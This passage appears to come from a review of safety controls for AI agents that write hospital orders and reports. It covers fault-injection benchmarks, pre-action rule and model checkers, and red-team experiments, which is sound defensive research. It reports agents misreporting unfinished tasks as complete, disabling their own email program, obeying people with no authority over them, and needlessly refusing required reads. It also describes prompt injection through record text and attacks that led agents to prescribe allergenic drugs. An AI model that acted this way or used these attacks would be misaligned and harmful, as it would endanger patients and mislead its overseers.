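| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.2% | 75.9% | 36 | 13 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 47.5% | 75.6% | 73 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.5% | 46.0% | 67 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% | 13.5% | 125 | 174 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.7% | 14.1% | 22 | 71 |

Llama and Phi completed more tasks with MedGuard but also damaged more records. Unsafe states also rose for Qwen2.5-14B and for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, the configuration with the largest gain in safe success. A likely reason is that MedGuard helps agents get past faults and write to the record, and some of what these models write is wrong. MedGuard checks whether the server saved an order but not whether 40 mEq was the right dose, so a hospital would still need parameter checks.

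Ministral's unsafe states fell in this test, but on a larger set of tasks with varied decision thresholds, they rose from 172 to 307 out of 504 in the runs that required an action. Its rate of safe success on the larger set still improved by about 23 points, but not because it carried out required actions more reliably.

Two further tests deliberately broke MedGuard's assumptions. In one, the server saved the order but hid it from the next search. All four models that Zhan and colleagues tested with MedGuard failed all 60 cases, because MedGuard sends another order when it finds no new one (the fourth step above). Hospital systems whose search results lag behind the record could cause the same error.

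In the other test, a separate program added an equivalent order while the agent was placing its own. MedGuard raised GPT-OSS's successes from 3 to 60 out of 120. MedGuard cannot distinguish the agent's order from the other one. On a ward, the other order could come from a doctor responding to the same potassium result. An idempotency key stored in each order would identify the agent's order, but it would not make a hidden order visible.

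The timing of the faults may also have made MedGuard look better than it was. MedGuard makes some requests before the agent does, so one of these could receive a temporary error meant for the agent. When Zhan and colleagues aimed the error at the agent's own request, GPT-OSS did 2.75 points worse with MedGuard than without it.

### The cost of a vague error message

Qwen3.5 did much worse with MedGuard on one group of tasks, which applied fixed rules to records from a different public dataset. Its successes fell from 481 to 297 out of 732 with faults, and even without faults they fell from 125 to 69 out of 138.

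Zhan and colleagues traced the losses to error messages. Qwen3.5 sometimes sent a search with an invalid parameter. Without MedGuard, it received a detailed error about the parameter and could correct the request. MedGuard replaced that error with a generic statement that verification had failed. The model then repeated invalid requests and never wrote the order. This pattern appeared in every run that MedGuard newly caused to fail, 56 of them fault-free and 234 faulted.

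On the same tasks, Qwen3.5's unsafe states fell from 12 to zero. A hospital that tracked only unsafe states would have counted this as a success, although many patients would have gone without their orders. GPT-OSS did not have this problem, and with MedGuard its successes on these tasks rose from 519 to 726 out of 732.

Zhan and colleagues did not test the obvious fix, which is to pass the original error on to the agent. A hospital's gateway could do this by returning "dose 400 is above the maximum of 60" instead of "request refused".

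Adding advice to an error message is less certain to help. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) broke tools in a private installation of GitLab, a system for managing software projects, and gave agents either recovery advice or a neutral reminder. In the three main comparisons, advice changed the success rate by −8.33, 0 and +1.06 points, but the last two results are inconclusive because some outcomes are missing. Revised advice did better on six related tasks, where at least 161 of 192 planned runs ended in the correct state, compared with 142 with neutral feedback. GPT-4o mini improved with the revised advice, while the stronger models already completed the cases where recovery was possible.

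A prompt's wording can affect a model's choices even when the facts stay the same. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) told OpenAI models that a request had timed out and gave them the correct idempotency key for a retry. Some prompts also displayed a second, useless key. When the prompt called this second key a "candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the correct key in only 10 of 40 decisions. It used the useless key in 11 and left the problem unresolved in 19. When the prompt called the second key an "alternative key string", Luna chose correctly 39 times. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. Luna's errors are another reason for the gateway to attach the key itself.

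### Stronger models and late requests

The models in MedToolFault are far weaker than the best available ones, so some of their failures may disappear with a better model. Several experiments outside medicine are relevant to this question.

Li describes two of the earlier experiments. *Did It Happen?* (Sun, 2026) uses matched pairs built from 81 templates for software-engineering tasks. The agent receives the same timeout in both halves of a pair, but the server has carried out the request in only one. Five models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a stable key or a way to query the request's status. IdempotencyBench (Swamy, 2026) tests several retry policies and counts the resulting actions in a ledger hidden from the agents. Swamy argues that whether an action happens exactly once depends on the software that executes it, not on the prompt. The reported results come from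 scripted agents, so they can show that a retry policy is unsafe but not how often a real model would make the mistake.

Li's own benchmark, LIMBO, covers nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in 25,930 runs on simulated business services. The six strongest created duplicates at very different rates depending on the fault:

| Fault | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The server acts, but its reply is lost | 0.5% |
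| The server acts, but returns an error | 8% |
| The request takes effect 90 seconds late | 56% |
| The network delivers the request twice | 74% |

Strong models handle a lost reply well because they check whether the action went through before repeating it, but that check cannot find a request still in transit. GPT-6 Astra did best on late requests but still duplicated the action in 25% of runs. When the network delivers a request twice, the agent sees no error, so only a key sent with the original request can help. Duplicates may be more common in practice, because every task in these tests told the agent to perform each action exactly once. Without that instruction, the duplicate rate for late requests rose from 58% to 71% in a comparison of six models.

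Letting agents look up recent actions can even lead to more duplicate writes. Among writes without a key, agents duplicated about 30% of those they could look up, but only 13% of those they could not. When they had nothing to check, the strongest models usually asked a person. Li found a similar effect on GPT-6 Sol with a guard that, like MedGuard, checked before repeating a write. When the guard announced that it would verify retries, the model asked for help less often, and its duplicates from late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

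Changing the services worked much better. When Li let every write accept an idempotency key, agents attached one in 98% of runs, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. *UndoBench* (2026) reports no duplicates in 960 runs with servers that recognised repeated requests. The agents still failed 21 of the 762 runs they could otherwise have completed. In 17 of these, the model provider's interface returned an error before the agent had called any tool, so an idempotency key could not have prevented the failure.

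Agents' reports are a poor way to find the remaining duplicates. In 90% of the runs where Li's agents created a duplicate, they reported the task as completed. A hospital therefore has to compare the gateway's log with the record, whichever model it uses.

### From test rates to hospital rates

The medical results come from a narrow set of tests. MedToolFault's 255 main test tasks come from ten templates and 88 groups of patients, so most of its many evaluations repeat the same tasks under different conditions. The record system is simulated, though it uses de-identified data from real patients, and no clinician judged how the errors would have affected patients. When Zhan and colleagues asked four models 100 read-only questions about other patient records, MedGuard had no clear advantage over the checklist with any of them. LIMBO tested current models but used no health records.

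Experimenters also decide how often the tools fail. MedToolFault assigns a fault to every faulted run. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tested one small Google model on two office tasks, with a timeout rate of up to 35% per call. At the highest rate, checking before a retry cut the share of runs with duplicate customer messages from 72% to 20%. The comparison agent was told to retry without checking, so the gap is larger than it would be for an agent left to its own judgement.

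To estimate its own risk, a hospital has to multiply such results by how often its systems fail. Suppose an agent places 1,000 orders a day and 2% of them time out, as in the earlier example. If the record system saved all 20 of those orders and only the replies were lost, the strongest models' rate of 0.5% would mean one duplicate about every ten days. If just two of the 20 were late requests, the 56% rate would mean about one duplicate a day. The hospital can get the number of timeouts from the gateway's log. To find out how many were late, it would have to compare the time the gateway sent each order with the time the record system saved it.

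## Experiments with rules and checkers before each action

Agents also make mistakes when every tool works and nobody is attacking them. They confuse left with right, cite outdated reports and close tasks that are still open. A hospital can check each write before it takes effect, using fixed rules or a second language model that compares the proposed action with the record. Experiments so far suggest that both help, but less than a hospital might hope.

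### Six agents in a simulated radiology department

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), from the Charité hospital in Berlin, reports the most detailed test, which used a simulated radiology department with invented patients. The agents recorded a finding and whether anyone had told the referring doctor about it, prepared the radiology part of a draft for a tumour board (a meeting where specialists plan cancer treatment), and updated the status of recommended follow-up scans.

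There were 48 scenarios. For 43 of them, the team wrote a second version in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as a transfer letter that puts a collapsed lung on the wrong side. These statements contained no instructions, so they were not prompt injections. Each of six agents ran all 91 versions at three levels of protection, for a total of 1,638 runs.

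The lowest level, "permissions only", also included input schemas, patient-consistency checks, idempotency and version checks, so it already covered many of the controls described in earlier sections. The second level added 11 rules, which checked, for example, that a cited report was the current version and that the record documented any phone call the agent claimed had happened. The third added a model-based checker, Gemma-4-31B, which received the proposed action and every document the agent could open. When an action was blocked, the agent received the reason and could revise the action twice.

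Three radiologists agreed in advance which statements each scenario permitted, required and forbade, and an ordinary program scored the runs against their list. A high-severity error was one that could immediately affect a patient's care, such as recording the wrong side of the body for a finding that needs treatment. The table shows the share of runs with at least one such error, averaged across the six agents.

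| Protection | All variants | No misleading document | Misleading document | Unnecessary blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | 14.9% | 25.0% | None possible |
| With 11 rules | 16.7% | 11.5% | 21.6% | 125 of 196 (64%) |
| With rules and model checker | 13.2% | 8.3% | 17.4% | 404 of 595 (68%) |

The rules may have had no effect overall, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 6.1 percentage points to a rise of 0.5. The two layers together had a clearer effect, a drop of 6.2 points with an interval from 3.0 to 9.5. These averages are exploratory because the team had planned to analyse each agent separately. No single agent showed a clear improvement. If medium-severity errors are included, the averages are about 36%, 34% and 31%, a smaller relative improvement.

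The choice of agent mattered more than the safeguards. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made high-severity errors in 7.3% of runs at the lowest level of protection, a lower rate than any of the other five agents had at the highest level. Eminovic and colleagues used another Claude model to help draft the scenarios, which may have given Sonnet 5.5 some advantage.

A block was unnecessary if the action would have been correct. At the highest level, 404 unnecessary blocks occurred in 546 runs, while the safeguards prevented high-severity errors in roughly 34 runs. That is about 12 unnecessary blocks for every run protected from such an error, although the justified blocks also stopped some less severe errors. At the second level, half of the unnecessary blocks came from one rule, which blocked any claim about status without a defined check. Blocking by default is easier to tolerate for drug orders, which have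 a short list of acceptable values, than for reports, which can contain many different claims about a patient.

The extra blocks did not detectably reduce the share of tasks the agents completed correctly, which was 60.1% at the lowest level and 64.9% at the highest. The agents could revise a blocked action immediately without interrupting anyone. A hospital that sent every blocked action to a radiologist would get a very different result.

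In 41 of the 170 runs with at least one justified block, a high-severity error still got through. Some agents removed only the claim that had triggered the block and resubmitted the rest of the misleading content.

### Why false statements pass

The 11 rules check the source of a statement but not its meaning. Suppose the department's report describes a collapsed right lung, and the agent records a collapsed left lung and cites that report. The report exists, is current, and belongs to the correct patient and examination, and "left" is a permitted value. The entry passes every rule because none of them compares "left" with the text of the report.

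A model-based checker can make that comparison, but misleading documents also cause it trouble, because a false statement with a source looks much like a true one. If the transfer letter gives the side as left and the report gives it as right, the checker has to detect the conflict and determine that the agent should have asked someone.

The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the relevant runs, and equally often in runs with and without a high-severity error, so they did not make these errors by skipping documents. Of the false high-severity statements they wrote in those runs, 58% cited the misleading document as the source. A rule that requires every statement to have a source cannot stop false statements that cite a misleading document.

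A stronger checker did not help either. Eminovic and colleagues replaced Gemma with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the checker for two of the agents. Claude blocked about half as many actions, but only 28% of its blocks were justified, compared with 32% of Gemma's, and high-severity errors did not fall. Each agent was run only once, so the test could have missed a modest improvement.

Of the high-severity errors, 55% arose when the agent reported the task as complete, often without having asked a question that the scenario required. The team recommends having a person confirm before an agent closes a task, a safeguard that would take fairly little work. They also suggest flagging any statement that conflicts with another source. Either would be a better use of a radiologist's time than reviewing everything.

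### CareConnect and the 179 wrong calls

Validation appears to work far better for booking appointments. In *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare*, Hasan, Salman and colleagues (2026) tested CareConnect, an agent that books, moves and cancels appointments through eight tools. Before each tool call runs, software checks it against a schema and what the agent has already looked up, so the agent should not be able to book a slot it has invented. Each slot's identifier is also tied to one doctor.

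In 680 test scenarios, the agent made 3,462 tool calls, of which 3,283 (94.8%) were correct. Hasan and colleagues state that the checks caught the other 179 before any reached the database.

This is easy to believe for badly formatted dates and invented slots, but harder to believe for the 56 scenarios that the agent failed. Eleven of these involved ambiguous dates, such as "next Friday" said on a Thursday. Suppose a patient says this on Thursday 8 October, meaning the 16th, and the agent books the 9th. If the slot is real, free and with the right doctor, none of the checks in the paper would reject the booking. Another 18 failures came from long conversations in which the model lost track of the patient's earlier requests, and those could also end in a valid booking that the patient didn't want.

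On a charitable reading, the agent may never have reached the booking step in those scenarios, or "caught" may apply only to calls that would have corrupted the database, which a booking on the wrong Friday would not do. The paper doesn't list which check stopped which error, so readers can't tell whether either explanation is right. It also doesn't test the agent without the checks, so it can't show how much they contributed.

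In the largest group of failures, 21 of the 56, the patient asked for something impossible, such as a particular doctor on a day when that doctor had no free slots, and the agent failed to find an alternative in the turns available. These failures are a nuisance, but they are less worrying because the patient knows there is no appointment.

Even if the claim is correct, 179 errors is a small sample. When none of n independent trials fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which here is 1.7%. At the same error rate, a hospital agent making 10,000 calls a day would make about 517 wrong calls, and up to nine of those could reach the database.

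The test conditions were also easy. The database held 30 invented patients and 60 invented healthcare providers, and the conversations were synthetic. The model was GPT-4o, now several generations old. A current model would probably make fewer wrong calls, but the improvement may be mostly in formatting. If so, a larger share of the remaining errors would be correctly formatted calls that a schema cannot catch.

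### How much of a policy fits into rules

Only some of the instructions in a hospital's safety policy can be turned into code. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what share can. They call the coded rules symbolic guardrails, which are checks in ordinary program code that give a definite answer.

MedAgentBench has no safety policy, so researchers had language models write one with 88 requirements. Fifty were based on the agent's job and tools, and 38 came from an automated analysis of what could go wrong. The researchers set aside 31 that only gave information, applied to the whole computer system instead of the agent, or made no sense for the available tools. They judged that code could enforce 34 of the remaining 57 (60%), compared with 42 of 51 for an airline agent and 17 of 18 for a voice assistant in a car.

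Across the three agents, most of the requirements that code could not enforce concerned the agent's tone, following a procedure in order, using common sense, or not making things up. Much of what went wrong in the radiology test was of this last kind. No clinician wrote or reviewed the medical policy, so the 60% figure is only a rough guide to what a real hospital would find.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, give the results of the experiment that followed. When the agent composed its own web requests, as in the original benchmark, 39% of the 300 runs broke at least one of the 23 requirements that the guardrails covered. Separate tools with typed parameters reduced this to 23%, and adding the guardrails reduced it to zero. The zero is unsurprising, because the guardrails block exactly the violations that the test counts. The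 drop from 39% to 23% is more informative, because it came from better tools alone.

Hong and colleagues also report that guardrails did not reduce the number of tasks the agents completed, and sometimes increased it. They suggest that a clear refusal prompts the agent to try a safe alternative, which fits what happened in Berlin.

Writing rules by hand is slow, so Mondl and colleagues had a language model translate the whole policy into Cedar, Amazon Web Services' permissions language. They then replayed the recorded runs through the new rules. The new rules blocked all 89 of the original runs that attempted a write, and 85 of the 86 runs that attempted one with the earlier guardrails in place.

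They present this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy. The rules do cover more, but a gateway that refused every write would score slightly higher. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before each write, and an agent in the original benchmark has nobody to ask for confirmation. They did not measure whether the agent could still do its job, but they warn that rules this strict can lead developers to turn the protection off entirely.

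### Model judges and planted errors

Testing model-based checkers requires known errors. Ghafouri took 193 correct recorded MedAgentBench runs and made 416 copies with one error each, plus 60 copies with harmless changes, such as fields in a different order. Six open-weight models then judged each run separately, without being told which kind it was. Comparing a model's verdicts on each faulty run and its correct original shows whether the model recognised the error or simply flags many runs.

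The judges' performance depended heavily on what they could see. Given only the task and the agent's final answer, they wrongly flagged 56% of the correct runs and did no better than chance at identifying the faulty ones. When they could also see the agent's tool calls, they still flagged around 40% of the correct runs. Adding the data that the record system had returned cut false alarms to about 7%. Showing them the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it made them worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a value. A hospital that uses a model as a checker should therefore give it the patient's data and leave out the agent's reasoning.

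Ghafouri also wrote a rule-based checker that could consult the full record. The table compares it with the average judge when the judge is given the complete run.

| Planted error | Caught by rules | Caught by the average judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 98% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 100% | 93% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 99% |
| Order that ignores the laboratory result | 100% | 78% |
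| Skipped laboratory check | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 70% | 49% |
| Action claimed but never taken | 100% | 80% |
| Wrong drug, test or referral code | 0% | 95% |
| All errors | 71% | 84% |

The rules and the judges missed different errors, and together they caught 97% of all errors, counting an error as caught by the judges if most of them flagged it. The rule checker caught no wrong codes because it had no rule for them. A narrow tool with a fixed list of drug codes and a single permitted unit would stop many of these errors without a judge.

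One judge, MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma trained on medical material, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine. In nine of 40 "safe" verdicts reviewed, the judge passed the run even though it wrote in its explanation that the agent's value contradicted the record.

Even a good judge produces mostly false alarms if errors are rare. If 1% of runs contained an error, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. In 10,000 runs with 100 errors, it might give 85 correct warnings and 255 false ones. At an error rate of 5%, 63% of its warnings would be correct.

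These figures probably overstate how well a checker would do if it had to decide before each action. The judges saw the whole run, including the agent's later actions, and each faulty run contained one clear error from a known list. Most of the medication orders also came from scripts, because the real agents had produced few suitable ones. The rule-based checker was guaranteed to raise no false alarms on the correct runs, because a run had to pass it to count as correct.

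### Choosing between rules and models

Rules catch every error they were written to catch, but no others. A model can catch errors that nobody anticipated, though it can also miss obvious ones. There is no good reason to rely on a model to catch a tenfold overdose, because a dose limit is easy to write as a rule. But if an agent writes "no clot" when the report reads "cannot exclude a clot", a model may be the only automatic way to catch the error.

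A rule also always gives the same answer for the same call against the same record, so a hospital can test it once and investigate any failure later. When Ghafouri repeated a tenth of the judgements, 93.4% were the same. In Berlin, the checker allowed 16 or 17 of 20 correct scripted runs, and the runs it blocked varied between attempts.

This matters more when an agent can try again. Suppose a checker catches a certain wrong action 80% of the time, and the agent submits that action three times. If the verdicts were independent, the chance that at least one attempt got through would be:

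```
1 − 0.8³  =  49%
```

Repeated verdicts usually agree, so the real figure would be lower. A hospital should still treat a second attempt at a blocked action with more suspicion than the first, and should send a third attempt to a person.

Rules take staff time to write and maintain but need almost no computation to run. A model-based checker needs little preparation, but it has to process the relevant documents again at every write. One candidate checker that Eminovic and colleagues rejected took about 25 minutes per run. Unnecessary blocks add more time because the agent has to redo work that was already correct. MiniMax M3, for example, took 171 seconds per run with both layers instead of 120, excluding the checker's own time.

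Neither approach has a clear advantage on false blocks. In the radiology test, about two-thirds of blocks were unnecessary with rules alone, and the proportion was similar with the model added. When Gemma was the agent, 73% of the rules' blocks were justified, compared with only 11% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, because an agent that makes few errors rarely needs to be blocked.

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues at Duke University, 2026), a design for coordinating patients' care, combines the two methods by leaving the final decision to rules. Each proposed action gets one of four verdicts: approve, revise, veto or escalate to a person. A model may extract facts from free text, but if its confidence is low, the action must go back for revision or to a person. Where possible, the design replaces vague clinical terms with measurements, so "haemodynamic instability" might become a mean arterial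 pressure below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes. Letting a model extract facts while rules make the decision is sensible, but so far the design is a proof of concept that has run only on old hospital records, and the team claims no benefit for safety or workload.

### Why scheduling looks easier than radiology

CareConnect's checks supposedly caught every error, while the checks in Berlin left high-severity errors in 13% of runs. CareConnect's better result cannot be due to better models, because the radiology agents in Berlin were much newer.

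The results differ partly because the studies counted different things as errors. In Berlin, a program compared every statement in the finished paperwork with the radiologists' list. If the Berlin study had counted only calls that broke the schema or named a nonexistent patient, the radiology agents would also have had a perfect record, even at the lowest level of protection, because the basic checks refused all such calls. CareConnect's claim may be true only under this narrow definition of error.

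The tasks also differ in how easily a program can check them. A program can look up whether a doctor is free at 10 a.m. on the 16th, because that is a field in a database. Which lung has collapsed may appear only in a paragraph of German prose, and a letter elsewhere may contradict it. Rules work well when the hospital's systems already hold the right answer in a form that a program can compare. If radiologists recorded the side of each finding in its own field, a rule could catch a wrong side as reliably as a double booking.

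The database doesn't record what the patient wants, though, and in this respect scheduling resembles radiology. The simplest protection is for the software to show the patient the full date, "Friday 16 October at 10 a.m.", and to book only after she agrees, since only she can check that it is what she wants.

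## Experiments with attackers

Unlike a failing tool or a confused model, an attacker looks for requests that the hospital's defences allow. Most experiments measure how easily an attacker can mislead a model, and only a few test a control outside the model. Researchers choose the attacks and sometimes keep only those that have already worked, so a 40% success rate does not mean that four in ten real attackers would succeed.

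### A medical application before and after a redesign

*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) provides the clearest comparison. It used invented patient records to test two designs of an application that writes medical reports, including reports on whether a patient has Covid-19. In the original design, one agent had every tool, and the software built the model's input from copies of the data held on the user's side of the connection. The redesign split the work among four agents, gave each an allow-list of tools and built the input on the server. It also screened incoming text for signs of an attack, and each agent started afresh with every request.

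The experiments used five small, cheap models and ran 20 attacks on each model for every combination of attack route and design tested. They tested the first of the three routes only on the original design and the other two on both designs, for a total of 500 attacks.

| Route | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| A logged-in user alters a request on its way to the server | 59% succeeded | Removed by construction, so not tested |
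| Misleading text in reference records that the agent retrieves | 31% | 10% |
| Misleading text in the free-text fields of the patient's record | 42% | 25% |

The first route stopped working because the server no longer used values that the attacker could alter. This protection doesn't depend on which model the hospital uses or how well the model resists manipulation. It is sufficient only if the attacker can do nothing but alter requests, because a user who can also write in the record can still use the free-text route.

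The other two routes had to stay open, because the agent needs the reference records and the clinical notes to write its report. Here the result depended mostly on the attacker's goal:

| Goal | Attacks on each design | Succeeded, original | Succeeded, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the agent use a tool it shouldn't | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Replace the report with other text | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 70 | 9 | 3 |
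| Change the diagnosis, through retrieved records | 50 | 24 | 10 |
| Change the diagnosis, through free-text fields | 30 | 23 | 22 |

None of the three remaining disclosures included a patient's record. In six of the seven tool attacks that the redesign stopped, the model still attempted the forbidden call, and the allow-list blocked it. These numbers are small but give direct evidence that a tool-level control can stop an attack after the model has failed to resist it.

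The effects of the other changes are harder to determine. The redesign stopped 43 attacks that had succeeded against the original. The allow-list stopped six of these and the text screening at most six, but the logs do not show which control stopped each of the other 31. Five attacks succeeded only against the redesign, which may be due to chance, since Kearns ran each attack once per model and design. He wrote the attacks and scored the results alone, knowing which design he was scoring, and grouped the attacks by goal after he had the results. No attacker adapted their attacks to the finished defences.

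After the redesign, the share of accurate reports rose from 72.5% to 86.5%. Each report took longer, and most of the models cost up to 20% more per report.

### Orders that look like clinical judgement

Of the 35 attacks that succeeded against the redesign, 32 changed the reported Covid-19 result or its probability. The attacker didn't need a forbidden tool or another patient's data, because the report-writing agent is meant to state a diagnosis. An altered report looks like any other, so a doctor may have no reason to question it.

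Agents that place orders have the same weakness. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulates workplaces in 14 fields, including a hospital where agents diagnose patients, plan treatment and prepare bills. An automated attacker refined each attack against an agent running GPT-5.1. The team then replayed the successful attacks on other agents, and a program checked the resulting records for whether each attack had worked. The medical results cover eight combinations of a model and the software that runs it.

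In one group of attacks, the user tried to make the agent prescribe a drug to which the patient was allergic. Agents complied with a plain request in 23% to 67% of cases, depending on the combination. Optimised attacks succeeded in 47% to 87% of cases, and in at least two-thirds of cases for seven of the eight combinations. The percentages suggest that each combination was tested on only about 30 cases, so small differences between agents mean little.

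By contrast, plain requests to collect unnecessary personal data never succeeded. Chen and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to refuse obvious privacy violations, but that an instruction to override an allergy looks like a clinical decision. Under optimised attack, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 collected the unnecessary data 93% of the time, while several other combinations never did.

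Attackers also often succeeded in getting agents to order needlessly expensive tests. Optimised attacks by the user led to an unnecessary high-cost test in 72% to 93% of cases for all but one combination. In another example, an attack hidden outside the user's request led an agent to order a colonoscopy and a pelvic MRI for a patient with straightforward haemorrhoids. Hidden attacks that aimed for an absurd number of tests, which is harder to justify than one extra scan, failed every time against five of the eight combinations.

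Isolation and allow-lists can stop attacks that need another patient's chart, an unlisted tool or an out-of-range dose. But as with the 40 mEq potassium order, they cannot detect whether a permitted scan order came from the doctor's reasoning or from text an attacker wrote.

Checks that read the chart can narrow this gap, for example by comparing each drug with the patient's recorded allergies. Kearns proposes going further in his application by copying the X-ray software's result straight into the report without passing it through the language model, but he has not tested this. In the potassium example, the gateway could likewise calculate the dose from the latest blood test. Planted text could then trigger an order, but only one that the hospital's rule supports.

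No such calculation exists for the decision to order a scan, so the hospital has to rely on a person to approve at least the expensive or invasive tests, and on somebody noticing if an agent starts ordering far more of them than before.

### Newer models and different agent software

Chen and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 with the later GPT-5.4 in the same agent software and found that attacks succeeded less often against the newer model but still often worked. Attacks by the user succeeded 60% of the time, down from 71%, and attacks hidden in tools or other material succeeded 38% of the time, down from 47%. The newer model also completed 86% of ordinary medical tasks, up from 66%.

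They conclude that the newer model was much more useful but that its security was largely unchanged. That understates the improvement, since attack success rates fell by about ten points, though they remain far too high for a system that prescribes drugs. The newer model did no better on allergies, where attacks by the user succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 80% for the older model. Both models are now some way behind the best available, so current rates may be lower.

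Changing the software around the model had a larger but uneven effect. With GPT-5.2, attacks by the user succeeded 71% of the time in OpenAI's Agents SDK and 43% in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. Hidden attacks succeeded at almost the same rate in both, 47% and 48%. The comparison somewhat favours OpenClaw because the team had refined the attacks on a different agent (the paper's example is OpenAI's software).

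Outside medicine, agents in two of the four software packages often made a harmful call and then refused the request. Anyone who read only the agent's answer would wrongly assume that it had not made the call. A gateway avoids this problem by deciding whether to allow a call before it runs.

### Reads that leave no trace in the answer

Most of the attacks described so far aimed to change a report or an order. An agent can also look up data it doesn't need, and its final answer may not show this, as in Ghafouri's faulty runs. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) gave agents three tools for looking up data on 100 invented patients. Two returned clinical information without names or dates. The third, marked as restricted in its description, returned identifiers such as names, addresses and insurance numbers. Every identifier was a unique fake value, so the team could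 search for it in the agent's answer.

Four of the nine tasks, such as checking an insurance membership, needed identifiers, while the other five, such as staging a patient's kidney disease, did not. The team varied the privacy instructions given to the agent and how the user made the request, from a plain question to several kinds of pressure. This produced 22,000 trials for each model and each phrasing of the requests, or 374,000 in total.

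Three of the five models often read identifiers they didn't need. Across three conditions (no privacy instruction, a short instruction and a full written policy), DeepSeek V4 Pro did this in 24% of trials, Qwen3.6-Plus in 19% and GPT-OSS-120b in 11%. User pressure caused nearly all of these reads. The rate was about 1% or less with a plain request, but between 43% and 76% when the user falsely claimed an approval.

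The full written policy reduced needless reads to between 1.3% and 6.7% of trials. Depending on the model, roughly half to nine-tenths of the remaining needless reads left no identifier in the answer, so an auditor who checked only the answers would have missed them. The extra data did not clearly improve the answers.

Claude Opus 4.8 made no needless reads at all, and GPT-5.5 made none under either privacy instruction. But Claude Opus 4.8 was overcautious under the short instruction, skipping 15% of the reads its tasks required.

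Lee and colleagues then tested a control that did not depend on the agent's own decision. They took 5,188 requests DeepSeek had made for identifiers under the full policy and passed them through three gates, each of which allowed or blocked a request before it ran.

| Gate | Needless reads allowed, of 1,356 | Necessary reads blocked, of 3,832 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek checks its own requests | 12 | 48 |
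| Claude Opus 4.8 checks them | 0 | 22 |
| A fixed rule based on the type of task | 0 | 0 |

The fixed rule scored perfectly by definition, because it used the same labels that the researchers used to score the gates. The two model-based gates also received the criterion behind those labels, so they would probably do worse in a hospital that had not written one down. Still, the fixed rule is the most practical of the three. If a hospital knows that an agent's job is to stage kidney disease, it can leave the identifier tool off that agent's list.

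Clinical notes often contain names, so a real hospital cannot separate identifiers from clinical facts as neatly as the experiment's tools did. The team tested only pressure from the user, not instructions planted in the records. The US rule that limits access to the minimum necessary data exempts treatment, so the experiment's standard is stricter than the legal one, and an unnecessary read does not necessarily break the law.

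Restricting only writes would not have prevented any of these reads. Hospitals also need to limit which data each task can request and to review the log of tool calls as well as the answers.

### Two weeks with few restrictions

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) show what can happen without such limits. They set up six agents running Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, and invited twenty AI researchers to interact with them for two weeks and try to break them. The agents had email, a chat server, file storage and the ability to run commands. They could use these tools without restriction and edit their own instructions. None of the work was medical.

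The team describes eleven cases of failure. Agents followed instructions from people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, damaged their own systems and used computing resources without limit. One agent had no tool for deleting an email it was supposed to keep secret, so it disabled its email program instead. Nobody had firm evidence that the secret was gone. In several cases, an agent reported that a task was complete when the state of the system contradicted the report.

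Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which kept it away from the researchers' computers. This did not protect what was inside the machine or connected to it, including the agents' own mailboxes. Similarly, no sandbox would protect the hospital systems that an agent could reach with a doctor's login.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often, because it has no comparison group and the researchers were looking for failures. Some of their attacks failed when agents refused to help with email spoofing or to tamper with data. Shapira and colleagues did not test any defences, so the study cannot show which control would have prevented the failures, though a healthcare technology company has since mapped its own defences to the cases.

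### Which defences the attackers faced

Of these experiments, only those by Kearns and by Lee and colleagues tested a control on tool calls. Kearns tested his allow-list as part of a larger redesign, and Lee and colleagues' gates handled requests from a single model that could not retry after a refusal. DTap compared models and agent software without a separate gateway between the agent and the hospital. *Agents of Chaos* placed almost no controls on its agents.

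*TwinGuard-Lite* (2026) comes closer to a hospital gateway. It applies fixed rules to proposed changes in a digital twin, a computer model of an individual patient, and tests whether false information can get past them. The attacker knows one of the rules and can forge the label that gives a change's origin. However, the test gives the gateway the true identity of the patient behind each change. A hospital would have to establish that identity itself, for example from an authenticated session. Otherwise, forged labels could defeat the check.

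*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) tested 13 models without tools on medical questions, with misleading instructions placed in the question or in accompanying documents. It also tested defences that filter the text. The benchmark grades the harm in each answer, and it found that a defence can reduce the number of successful attacks without reducing the number of severely harmful answers. The same could be true of a gateway. If it blocked a hundred needless scans but let through one drug that the patient was allergic to, its overall success rate would still be high.

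## Trials of hard limits on clinicians' orders

Hospitals limited what ordering software would accept long before language models existed, and some tested the limits on working clinicians in randomised trials. Unlike simulations, these trials can show what happens to real patients when software refuses an order.

### Soft stops and hard stops

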